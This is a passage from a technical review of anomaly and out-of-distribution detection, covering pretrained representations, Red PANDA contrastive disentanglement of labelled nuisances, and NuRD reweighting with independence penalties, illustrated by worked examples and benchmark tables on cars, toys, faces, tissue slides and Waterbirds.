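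The tests on images compare two ways of using the same representation. In each test, one value of an attribute is normal, such as one facial expression, and every other value is an anomaly. A nearest-neighbour detector uses normal images only, while a simple linear classifier also learns from labelled anomalies. These are the AUROCs with DINO, a network that learned from photographs without labels:

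| Attribute that defines the anomaly | Nearest neighbours | Classifier with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Camera height | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

DINO's representation contains information about beards, since the classifier could use it. The nearest-neighbour detector could barely use that information, because faces also differ in many other ways. But the comparison overstates the harm done by irrelevant features, because a classifier that has examples of the anomalies has an advantage even when there are no irrelevant features.

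### What pretraining and augmentation supply

Few detectors start without assumptions. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an engineer who selects features by hand has already decided what is relevant, and training methods can build in the same kind of choice less visibly. In contrastive training, for example, a network learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. If the copies are flipped or shifted, the network learns to disregard orientation and position. This helps for recognising objects, but it can make a detector miss a label printed back to front or stuck in the wrong place.

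These assumptions can have a large effect. Reiss and colleagues compared DINO with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. With nearest-neighbour scoring, DINO reached an AUROC of 0.971 on CIFAR-10 and 0.939 on a collection of bird species, while the masked autoencoder reached 0.781 and 0.731. The masked autoencoder mostly matched images by colour, while DINO matched them by what they showed. Both used the same normal data, so the difference came from the pretrained networks. Matching by colour might well be more useful for other tasks, such as inspecting paint.

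*No Free Lunch* also tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. The researchers labelled the normal images with the values of one attribute and trained a network to classify them, which makes the network concentrate on that attribute. Average AUROCs with nearest-neighbour scoring were:

| Images | Labels for the right attribute | No labels | Labels for a wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
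| Cars | 0.833 | 0.762 | 0.643 |
| Posed faces | 0.902 | 0.833 | 0.760 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.619 | 0.542 | 0.572 |

On cars and posed faces, detection was worse with labels for the wrong attribute than with no labels. The most striking case was detecting unfamiliar car models, where the AUROC was 0.968 with labels for the car model and 0.671 with labels for the camera's direction.

Tabular data shows how much image detectors depend on pretraining. A column might hold a temperature or a bank balance, so a network has no general knowledge from other data to apply to it. Reiss and colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour detector on the raw numbers with two methods that learn a representation from the table itself. The detector on the raw numbers did best, with an average AUROC of 0.902, against 0.894 and 0.876 for the learned representations.

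### Do larger networks close the gap?

Larger pretrained networks have made image detectors more tolerant of harmless changes. In the factory tests of the previous section, detectors built on DINOv3 lost about half as much performance under changed conditions as those built on three older networks. A huge variety of training photographs presumably includes the same objects in many kinds of light, which helps a detector ignore changes in lighting.

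This progress counts against a simple reading of *No Free Lunch*, which is that detectors should eventually get worse as representations become richer. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and found that those better at classifying ImageNet photographs were generally also better at detecting out-of-distribution images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, softmax confidence missed 83.2% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2.

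That still leaves more than half of the outsiders undetected, and the best of four scores based on class outputs accepted 44.8%. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment will fix this, because the detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. A distance score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and a confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose.

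They trace the errors of distance scores to two causes. One is that the network sometimes never learned the features that would distinguish an anomaly from normal data. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

In other cases the useful features are present but irrelevant ones obscure them. To measure this, Li and colleagues used the outsiders to choose a smaller set of features for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet. An operator could not make that choice in advance, and no single choice suited every kind of outsider. With one of the networks, the features that best revealed new classes of object made textures, plants and animals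 harder to detect.

Both problems shrank with size but remained in the largest network. Even a linear classifier trained on labelled examples from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD separated them with an AUROC below 0.95. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. The best existing score did worse than the linear classifier, and choosing features with knowledge of the outsiders made up much of the difference.

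Some of the gain from pretraining may also come from training on images like the test outliers. Several of the best networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, before being fine-tuned on the known classes. Their AUROCs rose sharply, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. This is encouraging for an operator whose anomalies resemble something in the pretraining data, but it is weak evidence of how well the networks would detect defects that no one has photographed.

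A detector can also score poorly because the test is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that reached an AUROC of only 0.326 when memos were the class it was supposed to flag. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's normal examples included them, so treating memos as normal was correct. After Balachandran removed memos from both the training data and the normal examples, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

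Correcting the mistake didn't remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Balachandran retested the detector, this time properly holding out four kinds of document, one at a time. A linear classifier given labelled outsiders beat it by 7 to 14 points of AUROC on the same measurements. The gap was wider for one topic in a collection of newsgroup posts, where the classifier scored 0.882 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Balachandran attributes part of the gap to the Mahalanobis distance, which shrinks differences in the features that vary most, even though those features can hold much of the useful information.

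Even a much better network would need someone to specify what it should represent. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* describes a hypothetical perfect foundation model, a large general-purpose network that can produce any representation on request. For bird photographs, the ideal request would be the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. But the anomaly might be in the beak, the plumage or the background, and the normal photographs don't show which.

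Examples of anomalies can show which differences matter, but only for anomalies like them. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then classified bottles and cans as outsiders, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions for a broad collection of outsiders. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on known classes in altered styles fell by more than 10%. An operator who can instead label a feature to ignore, such as the camera angle, doesn't have to guess what the anomalies will look like.

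## How does contrastive disentanglement remove a nuisance that has been labelled?

The operators of a factory with several fixed cameras usually know which camera took each picture, so they can label every normal image with its camera and train the detector to ignore differences between cameras. Cohen and colleagues' method, Red PANDA, needs only this kind of label.

Where no such labels exist, another network can sometimes produce them. Cohen and colleagues used CLIP to label pictures of shoes as photographs or sketches, and it was right 99.97% of the time. Photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart, so this result is weak evidence that CLIP could label a lamp that has lost a fifth of its brightness.

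Red PANDA rests on a method from Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *A Contrastive Objective for Learning Disentangled Representations*. They want a representation z of each image x that meets two conditions. If n is the labelled nuisance and y stands for all the other features, the conditions are:

- invariance: P(n | z) = P(n), so that knowing z doesn't help anyone guess the nuisance
- informativeness: I(y; z) = I(y; x), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so that z reveals as much about the other features as the image does

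Locatello and colleagues proved that disentanglement is impossible without labels or assumptions. Their theorem doesn't rule out the first condition, because the nuisance has labels. But y has no labels, so training can promote the second condition only indirectly.

### Contrasting images only within a group

Red PANDA starts with a network that has already learned to recognise everyday objects. It splits the normal training images into groups by nuisance value, for example one group per camera angle. Each training step takes 32 images from each of four groups and adjusts the network f to lower this loss for every image xᵢ:

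L_con = log Σⱼ exp(sim(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) / t)

The sum runs only over images xⱼ with the same nuisance value as xᵢ. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature t is 0.1, which makes close neighbours count far more than distant ones. Lowering the loss pushes apart the representations of images that share a nuisance value until they cover the surface of a sphere evenly.

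A small example with two poses shows why the restriction to one group matters. Suppose there are four car models, A to D, each photographed from the front and from the side, and each representation is a point on a circle. One encoder spaces all eight images evenly, 45° apart, with the front views on the upper half of the circle and the side views on the lower half. A second encoder puts the four models at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and gives both views of a model the same point. The average losses are:

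| Encoder | Contrast with all images | Contrast within a pose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate halves for the two poses | 7.77 | 7.42 |
| One point per model | 10.00 | 0.69 |

Ordinary contrastive training compares every image with every other, so it gives a lower loss to the first encoder, which keeps two views of the same car apart by recording the pose. Training within a pose never compares those two views. It gives a lower loss to the second encoder, because the first crowds the front views into half the circle.

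If every group covers the sphere evenly, the groups all have the same distribution. By Bayes' theorem, a representation then carries no information about its group, which is the invariance condition.

With only four images per pose, an encoder could put the side views at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, in the gaps between the front views. The loss would still be 0.69, but the pose would be obvious from the position. Hundreds of images per pose leave no such gaps, so the method needs large groups. On CelebA, where each celebrity formed a group, Kahana and Hoshen trained only on people with at least 20 pictures, which left out 38% of the people and 19% of the images.

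### Keeping the other features

An encoder can also spread images over a sphere according to a trivial detail, such as pixel noise, and ignore everything else. Its representations would then contain no information about the camera angle or defects. Two further losses are meant to prevent this.

The first pulls together two versions of the same image, A₁(x) and A₂(x), such as the original and a blurred copy:

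L_aug = −sim(f(A₁(x)), f(A₂(x)))

Pixel noise differs between the two versions, so an encoder that relied on it would give them different representations and a higher loss.

The second loss trains another network, G, to rebuild the image from its representation and its nuisance label:

L_rec = ℓ(x, G(f(x), n))

Here ℓ measures the difference between two images by comparing their features in a pretrained network. G receives the camera angle as a label, so the representation f(x) needn't contain it, but f(x) must supply everything else that G needs. The full loss is L_con + L_aug + 0.3 L_rec.

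Kahana and Hoshen removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. They used SmallNORB, a dataset of toys photographed from known angles, with the toy's identity as the nuisance. They then trained separate classifiers to recover the toy's identity, the camera's direction, the camera's height and the lighting from the representation. Random guessing would identify the toy about 2% of the time.

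| Version | Toy recovered (lower is better) | Other features recovered, on average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 14.3% | 78.5% |
| Contrast with all images | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| No L_aug | 5.7% | 55.5% |
| No L_rec | 7.1% | 73.0% |
| No pretraining | 25.3% | 70.1% |
| A standard set of image edits in L_aug | 24.4% | 64.3% |

The second row confirms the point of the circle example. Without L_aug the toy is harder to recover, but so are the other features, and with neither L_aug nor L_rec those features can be recovered only 16.6% of the time. L_rec matters more on the shoe pictures, where Kahana and Hoshen checked whether each test image's nearest neighbour matched it in both the type of shoe and the gender the shoe was made for. It did in 90% of cases with L_rec and 53% without.

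Even the complete method loses other information when it removes the nuisance. An older method, ML-VAE, left the toy almost fully recoverable (96.8%) but preserved more of the other information (94.4%, against 78.5% for the complete method). Most of that gap is in the camera's direction, which was recoverable 98.2% of the time with ML-VAE and 68.4% with the complete method. If an anomaly had consisted of an unusual camera direction, the more invariant representation would have been worse for finding it.

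The choice of edits, shown in the last row of the table, affects what the network learns to ignore. In a test with synthetic cars, a classifier could recover 96.0% of poses when the edits included blur, but only 72.5% when horizontal flips replaced it, because a flipped car points the other way. Red PANDA therefore uses only blur, higher contrast and higher saturation, and for the shoe pictures it uses only blur.

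These choices suit toys and shoes better than factory inspection. A network that learns to give sharp and blurred images similar representations may respond only weakly to a hairline scratch. Both papers also shrink every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which would erase many scratches.

### Scoring a test image

After training, Red PANDA discards G and the nuisance labels. It stores the representations of the normal images and rates a test image x by

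S(x) = Σᵢ sim(f(xᵢ), f(x))

where the sum runs over the k most similar stored images. Cohen and colleagues set k to 1. They describe S as a distance, but the formula adds up similarities, so a low S means an anomaly. To get an anomaly score in the usual sense, with high values for unfamiliar inputs, one can use −S.

Suppose the training data in the circle example lacked the side view of car A. An encoder that has learned to ignore pose might place that view 10° from the front view of A, which gives S = cos 10° = 0.98. A new car model that lands 40° from its nearest neighbour has S = cos 40° = 0.77, so a detector that flags everything below 0.9 would flag only the new model. The encoder that keeps the poses on separate halves would place the side view of A in the gap left by the missing data, 45° from its neighbours. Its S would be 0.71, and the detector would raise a false alarm.

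This score is in some tension with the training, because nearest-neighbour scoring treats images in sparse regions as anomalies, while L_con pushes normal images to spread evenly, which would leave no sparse regions. On a circle with thousands of images, every possible anomaly would have a close neighbour. Cohen and colleagues reply that the real representation has so many dimensions that dense and sparse regions remain distinguishable. That seems reasonable, since even a large training set can't fill a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, but the evidence for it is the test results rather than a proof.

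### The pseudo-anomaly tests

Existing benchmarks couldn't show whether the method worked, so Cohen and colleagues built new ones from image datasets with several labelled features. They chose one feature as the nuisance, withheld some values of a relevant feature as true anomalies, and removed some pairings from the training data, as described earlier. The test set contains familiar images (whose pairing occurred in training), pseudo-anomalies and true anomalies.

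On the synthetic cars, the true anomalies are five car models, and one further model is missing from training at each of 24 camera angles. The SmallNORB test has the same design, with 18 camera directions as the nuisance and one toy from each category as the anomalies. This reverses the roles in Kahana and Hoshen's experiment, where the toy was the nuisance. The shoe test, described earlier, uses slippers as the anomaly.

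Three scores, each an AUROC, compare different pairs of groups:

- AD (anomaly detection) compares true anomalies with all normal images, including pseudo-anomalies. The ideal is 1.
- PA (pseudo-anomalies) compares pseudo-anomalies with familiar images. The ideal is 0.5, since a detector that ignores the nuisance has no reason to rank either group higher.
- RA (relative abnormality) compares true anomalies with pseudo-anomalies. The ideal is 1.

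PA means little by itself, because a detector that assigns scores at random also gets 0.5. RA would expose it. These are the results:

| Detector | Cars PA | Cars RA | SmallNORB PA | SmallNORB RA | Shoes PA | Shoes RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network (DN2) | 0.564 | 0.916 | 0.819 | 0.768 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Pretrained network adapted to normal data (MeanShifted) | 0.595 | 0.917 | 0.870 | 0.811 | 0.790 | 0.386 |
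| Network trained from scratch (CSI) | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.575 | 0.873 | 0.412 |
| Red PANDA with one contrast over all images (SimCLR) | 0.519 | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.638 | 0.642 | 0.510 |
| Red PANDA | 0.506 | 0.980 | 0.581 | 0.943 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

Red PANDA's clearest success is on SmallNORB, where it ranks true anomalies above pseudo-anomalies in 94% of comparisons, against 81% for the best competitor. CSI has a slightly better PA but detects anomalies poorly, with an AD of 0.618. Over three repeated runs, Red PANDA's PA averaged 0.553 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the 0.581 in the table is, if anything, worse than its typical result.

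The overall score, AD, would have shown little of this on its own. On SmallNORB, Red PANDA has an AD of 0.953 and MeanShifted 0.948, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Pseudo-anomalies are a small share of the normal test images, so ranking them badly barely lowers AD.

None of the three scores is a false-alarm rate, but we can roughly estimate one from PA if the anomaly scores of familiar images and pseudo-anomalies follow bell curves of equal width. If the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raise an alarm, then on SmallNORB, MeanShifted would flag about 48% of pseudo-anomalies and Red PANDA about 9%.

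On the shoes, the same estimate gives Red PANDA a false-alarm rate of about 20% on pseudo-anomalies, against 12% for DN2. DN2 and the SimCLR version both have a better PA than Red PANDA's 0.711, but they avoid false alarms mainly by being insensitive. Their ADs are 0.500 and 0.567, against 0.781 for Red PANDA, which is also the only detector that ranks slippers above the harmless pairings much more often than chance. Still, an operator who set a threshold on familiar shoes would get many false alarms from harmless pairings.

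These figures come from the paper's 2022 version. Cohen and colleagues published a revised version in 2023. One of its benchmarks adds nuisance changes to the factory images of MVTec AD.

### Equal distributions don't guarantee matching images

The within-group loss can reach its minimum even when the encoder gets every match wrong. In the circle example, suppose the encoder maps the side view of A to the same point as the front view of B, the side view of B to the same point as the front view of C, and so on around the circle. Each pose still covers the same four points, so L_con is still 0.69 and the pose still can't be inferred from the points. L_rec doesn't penalize the mismatches either, because G receives the pose label and can learn a different mapping for each pose.

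Such an encoder can miss anomalies. A cracked part seen from the side might get the representation of a sound part seen from the front, and its S would be close to 1. Kahana and Hoshen call the missing property alignment, meaning that a representation stands for the same features in every group. Both papers acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee alignment, but report that it usually emerges in practice. Kahana and Hoshen suggest that G is easier to train when the groups share one layout, which pushes the encoder towards alignment. Pretraining probably helps too, since two views of a car start out with fairly similar representations.

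The groups must also contain roughly the same mix of relevant features. Kahana and Hoshen assume that nuisance and relevant features are uncorrelated, but every pseudo-anomaly test breaks this assumption by removing a pairing, which creates a correlation. If the side view of car model A is missing, L_con spreads the other three side views 120° apart, while the four front views stay 90° apart, so at most one car model can have the same point in both poses. One missing model among a hundred has little effect, which may be why the method does so well on the cars.

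The mismatch on the shoes is much larger. The training photographs include boots but no sandals, while the sketches include sandals but no boots. L_con pushes the two groups towards the same distribution, so it could bring photographed boots and sketched sandals close together. This may explain some of the weak result, although photographs and sketches also look very different.

If camera 1 in a factory sees only left-hand brackets and camera 2 only right-hand ones, a method that makes the two groups indistinguishable is likely to erase the difference between left and right. The detector may then accept a left-hand bracket on the right-hand line. Cohen and colleagues expect results to deteriorate badly when groups overlap so little.

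Removing several nuisances at once makes the groups smaller. Three cameras and four lamp settings give 12 combinations, and each needs enough images to cover the sphere. Cohen and colleagues tested only one nuisance at a time, though they expect the approach to extend to several.

### Results on birds and tissue slides

All the nuisance values in the pseudo-anomaly tests also occur in training, and only the pairings are new. A factory that installs a new camera has a harder problem, because the encoder was not trained to ignore that camera. The test images are also synthetic or carefully curated, and Cohen and colleagues warn that disentanglement methods perform worse on ordinary photographs.

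Carvalho and colleagues tested Red PANDA on tissue slides from hospitals that were absent from training. With three hospitals in the training data, these were the average AUROCs for detecting tumours:

| Detector | Training hospitals | Two new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.836 | 0.753 |
| MeanShifted | 0.721 | 0.715 |
| Red PANDA | 0.715 | 0.696 |

STFPM, a teacher–student detector, lost about 8 points at the new hospitals, while Red PANDA lost only 2. But STFPM still performed clearly better there than Red PANDA, and it had used no hospital labels. MeanShifted also used no hospital labels and lost less than one point, so Red PANDA's small loss is not evidence that its labels helped.

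They also tested Red PANDA on Waterbirds, with one kind of bird as normal and the other as the anomaly. The training data had 3,498 pictures with a land background and only 184 with water. Red PANDA's AUROC was 0.732 on land and 0.691 on water, a drop of 4.1 points. The five other detectors dropped by 4.5 to 6.9 points, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. With so few pictures on water, the encoder had little data for learning what the two groups share. Adding an invariance penalty, of the kind the next section describes, improved Red PANDA on both collections.

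The results on real images are much weaker than those on toys and synthetic cars. Reiss and colleagues, from the same research group as Cohen, wrote in 2022 that this kind of disentanglement was "still in its infancy" and that nuisance labels are often unavailable.

### Later contrastive methods

One way to avoid wrong matches is to photograph the same object under several values of the nuisance. *PiCo* (2026) does this with a robot that changes an object's pose relative to the camera. Training pulls the resulting views together, so the encoder learns from true pairs instead of inferring them from the overall distributions. The invariance covers only the poses the robot can produce. The method also requires someone to collect the pairs, which is easy when the nuisance is camera angle but impossible when it is the hospital and each hospital has different patients.

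Red PANDA's contrast gives images from other groups a weight of zero. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis, Picard and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the temperature for each pair according to the probability that the second image comes from the same domain as the first, so that images from similar domains count more. On a variant of the handwritten digits with an unseen test domain, this method beat others designed for new domains. The test was of classification, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect anomalies.

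*CLEAR* (Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard, 2025) addresses the reverse case, in which the relevant feature is labelled and the nuisance is not. Its network gives each image two representations, one for content and one for style. For the content part, let pos be the total similarity to images of the same class and neg the total similarity to images of other classes. The loss is −log(pos / (pos + neg)), which pulls images of the same class together. For the style part, the loss is −log(neg / (pos + neg)), which penalises grouping images by class. If pos is 3 and neg is 1, the content loss is 0.29 and the style loss is 1.39. Reversing the sign of the content loss would also discourage this grouping, but that loss could fall without limit and dominate the training.

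Sun and colleagues report better classification of unseen combinations of content and style. This could help an OOD detector, which starts from labelled classes. The method has no obvious use in a factory whose training images are all labelled "normal", since there is no other class to contrast them with.

Kahana and Hoshen's method also needs separate groups, whereas many nuisances vary continuously. Tong, Harris and Grosso (2026), in *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection*, deal with one from particle physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider measure the energy of jets, which are sprays of particles, and a calibration error of a few per cent can change the data in a way that looks like a new particle. Tong and colleagues don't try to make the representation invariant to this error. They train the encoder so that the error changes the representation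 in a simple, predictable way:

log [p(z | ν) / p(z | 0)] = ν g(z)

Here ν is the size of the calibration error, p(z | ν) is the density of normal data at that error, and g is a second network that learns how strongly the density in each region responds to the error. Doubling the error doubles the change in log density. If g(z) is 2 in some region, an error of 0.025 raises the density there by about 5%.

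The anomaly test then measures how much better a flexible model fits the observed data than the standard prediction does, and subtracts the improvement that a calibration error alone could provide. Suppose the flexible model improves the fit by 75 and a calibration error accounts for 30. The result is 45, which is the average for normal data in the paper's set-up. Without the subtraction, the result would be 75, which is more than three standard deviations above that average and would look like a discovery.

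In simulated collisions, Tong and colleagues compressed 57 measurements into four numbers and shifted the jet energies up and down by 2.5%. A test that ignored calibration gave results that looked like a signal. Adding the correction to an ordinary contrastive encoder didn't fix this, because that encoder turned a smooth change in energy into an irregular change in the representation. With the new encoder, statistical tests on 400 simulated datasets per setting found no significant difference between shifted and unshifted results. Tong and colleagues report that the method still detects several kinds of simulated new particle.

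This approach keeps information that an invariant representation would discard, but it requires training data from simulations with known calibration errors. It also evaluates about 10,000 collisions together, so an operator can't use it to identify which individual input is the anomaly.

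## How do reweighting and independence penalties remove a known nuisance?

Red PANDA uses nuisance labels to decide which images to compare. The same labels can also set how much each training image counts, or how heavily to penalise a network for keeping nuisance information. Zhang and Ranganath (2023) do both for OOD detectors in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, to catch the shared-nuisance outliers that Ming and colleagues studied, such as a water scene that a bird classifier accepts as a waterbird.

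### Giving rare combinations more weight

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and equal numbers of water and land backgrounds. If 90% of the birds are on their usual background, a classifier can be right 90% of the time from the background alone. If all four combinations were equally common, the background would not help predict the type of bird.

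Let x be the image, y the class and z the background. The training data follow

p(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p(y | z) p(z)

and the goal is a distribution in which class and background are independent:

p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p(y) p(z)

The images of each combination look the same in both, so dividing the second line by the first leaves a simple weight for each training image:

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

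| Combination | Images | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |

The classifier then trains on the weighted errors, so misclassifying a waterbird on land counts nine times as much as misclassifying one on water.

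This weight comes from nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), which Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting classifier never does worse than guessing from the class frequencies, however the link between class and background changes. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the conditions hold whenever the image shows the background. The theorem covers only the known classes. For outliers, there is only a plausible argument that a classifier whose training doesn't reward relying on water should be less confident about a boat.

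A drawback of reweighting is that a few images carry much of the weight. The 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw². Discarding common images until every combination has 50 would leave even fewer, 200. When Zhang and Ranganath tried discarding images, softmax confidence detected outliers about as well as with reweighting, but the Mahalanobis distance did worse and the classifier made more mistakes on known birds.

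Real data can be more lopsided. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 4,795 images in the standard Waterbirds training set, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. Weighting all four combinations of bird and background equally would make those 56 images count for a quarter of the training. Reweighting can't help with pseudo-anomalies such as the lawful woman bus driver, because a combination missing from the training data has no examples to reweight.

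### What full invariance would cost

Training the network on the original data so that nobody can infer the background from its representation would also remove most of the information about the birds. This is because anyone who can read "waterbird" from the representation can guess "water" and be right 90% of the time.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated how much is lost. Take a class Y and a nuisance A with two values each, both of which the input fully determines. If a representation Z reveals nothing about A, the most it can reveal about Y is

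H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

Here H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty split, and Δ is the share of waterbirds on water minus their share on land. In the example, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the representation can keep at most 0.2 of the 1 bit that separates the two kinds of bird.

A representation can reach that limit by recording the type of only 200 of the 1,000 birds. On water, it records all 50 landbirds and 50 of the 450 waterbirds. On land, it records all 50 waterbirds and 50 of the 450 landbirds. It marks the other 800 birds as unknown. Each of the three labels is then equally common on both backgrounds and gives no information about the background, but the classifier has no type information for four-fifths of the birds.

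Conversely, Zhao and colleagues show that a representation that keeps all the information about Y must contain at least as much information about A as Y does, which is 0.53 bits here.

Reweighting removes the conflict, because Δ is zero once all four combinations have equal weight. The network can then keep the full bit of information about the bird and drop the background. This is why Zhang and Ranganath require independence only under the reweighted distribution.

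Ignoring the background still lowers accuracy while the old correlation holds. On a version of Waterbirds with 90% of the birds on their usual background, Puli and colleagues measured 91% accuracy with ordinary training and 85% with NuRD. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy fell to 66% with ordinary training but only to 83% with NuRD.

### Penalising the nuisance that remains

A classifier trained on reweighted data can still have the background in its representation, even if its outputs make little use of it. This matters for the Mahalanobis distance, which works on the representation. For detectors of that kind, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty to the weighted classification loss:

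loss = L(f(x); y) + λ I(z; r(x), y)

f(x) is the classifier's output and r(x) is the representation. I measures how much the representation and the class y together reveal about the background, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate I, they train a second network, the critic, to predict the background from r(x) and y. If the critic can only guess between two equally common backgrounds, the penalty is 0. If it is right 90% of the time and assigns each prediction a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.37. The main network lowers its loss by making the critic's predictions worse.

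The class has to be part of the penalty because a representation can appear independent of the nuisance while still depending on it. Suppose shape and brightness both range from 0 to 1 in normal data, and the representation is their sum, minus 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. The result is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every brightness, so it carries no information about the brightness. But an outlier with a shape of −0.3 and a brightness of 0.8 gets 0.5, a normal value. If the critic also receives the shape, it can recover the brightness by subtraction, and the penalty rises. In the bird experiments, leaving out the class made detection worse.

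Puli and colleagues also use the penalty because some features mix class and nuisance in a way that reweighting doesn't undo. In one simulation, the class y is 0 or 1, the nuisance z is a number, and the network receives y + z with little noise and y − z with a lot. In balanced data, z averages 0 in both classes, so a high y + z correctly suggests class 1. But if z averages −0.9 in class 1 and 0.9 in class 0, then y + z averages 0.1 in class 1 and 0.9 in class 0, and a high value suggests the wrong class. Adding the two features cancels the nuisance and gives 2y. When z shifted this way, ordinary training reached 39% accuracy and NuRD reached 58%, close to the 62% possible with the sum.

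The penalty takes a lot of computation because the critic needs retraining after every step of the main network. It also removes only part of the nuisance information. In Zhang and Ranganath's test with a correlation of 0.9, a separate classifier could tell water from land with an AUROC of 0.935 using the ordinary representation and 0.745 using the penalised one.

*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) warns that statistical constraints of this type can be hard to optimise and may not produce a model that performs well when conditions change. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that training a network on Waterbirds against an adversary that predicted the background did not consistently make the background harder to recover. Among the methods it compared, those that hid the background better were not always more accurate on the hardest combination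 of bird and background.

### Fewer misses on familiar backgrounds

Ming and colleagues had already tried five methods of domain generalisation, which use several training environments to prepare a model for new ones. They treated each background as an environment. The table compares these with reweighting on Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, using the energy score to detect land and water scenes without birds:

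| Training method | What it demands | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | One rule that is best in every environment | 0.813 |
| Risk extrapolation | Similar errors in every environment | 0.813 |
| Domain-adversarial network | A representation that hides the environment | 0.811 |
| Conditional domain-adversarial network | The same, within each class | 0.821 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Low errors in the worst environment | 0.829 |
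| Ordinary training | – | 0.821 |
| Reweighting | Equal weight for all combinations | 0.869 |

The figure for ordinary training comes from Zhang and Ranganath's own runs; Ming and colleagues got 0.810 in theirs. Reweighting scored almost 5 points higher than ordinary training. Zhang and Ranganath call the gain statistically significant, but it is only about twice its standard error over four runs, so this comparison alone is not strong evidence. Reweighting also improved softmax detection on coloured digits and celebrity faces, which is more persuasive.

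They attribute the other methods' failure to how the environments were defined. The first two methods compare environments, but a network can detect whether an image shows water or land, so it can learn a separate rule for each and satisfy both methods' requirements. The domain-adversarial network enforces independence on the original data. Zhao and colleagues' formula implies that complete independence at a correlation of 0.7 would remove 0.4 of the 1 bit of information about the birds. The conditional version avoids most of this loss, but Zhang and Ranganath prove that it is still less robust than reweighting for some kinds of data.

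Group distributionally robust optimisation can shift weight from water images to land images, but this doesn't change the mix of birds on each background, so 70% of the birds on water are still waterbirds. The method could counter the correlation if the groups were combinations of bird and background, so the table doesn't test it at its best.

The penalty helped the Mahalanobis distance on Waterbirds and on the faces at a correlation of 0.7. At 0.9, the results on faces varied too much between runs to show a gain, and there was no gain on the coloured digits. Zhang and Ranganath suspect the design of the digit task caused this. The label matches the digit only 75% of the time, so each class contains both zeros and ones. Without colour, a class forms two clusters, and a single Gaussian fitted to the class has its highest density in the empty space between them.

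The training method also has to suit the anomaly score. On house numbers, an easy set of outliers, adding the penalty raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.990 to 1.000 at a correlation of 0.9. For softmax confidence, the AUROC was 0.963 with reweighting alone, 0.915 with ordinary training, and only 0.698 with reweighting and the penalty. An operator who added the penalty but kept the softmax score would miss many more outliers.

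All these experiments test whether a detector misses outliers, mostly on familiar backgrounds. They include no known birds in unfamiliar places, so they can't show whether reweighting prevents false alarms when conditions change. Zohrabi and colleagues found that a biased classifier can be unsure about normal inputs from rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. Reweighting may well help with these inputs, but nobody in these studies counted alarms at a fixed threshold.

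### Using the edge of the image as a label

Reweighting requires information about the background of each training image, but this doesn't have to come from a human label. In the bird pictures the bird is near the middle, so Puli and colleagues used the outer border as the nuisance. They blanked out the central 196 × 196 pixels of each 224 × 224 image and trained a classifier to predict the bird from the remaining 23%. Its predicted probability serves as p(y | z) in the weight. This method produced the 83% accuracy under a reversed correlation, while a classifier trained on balanced data reached 90%.

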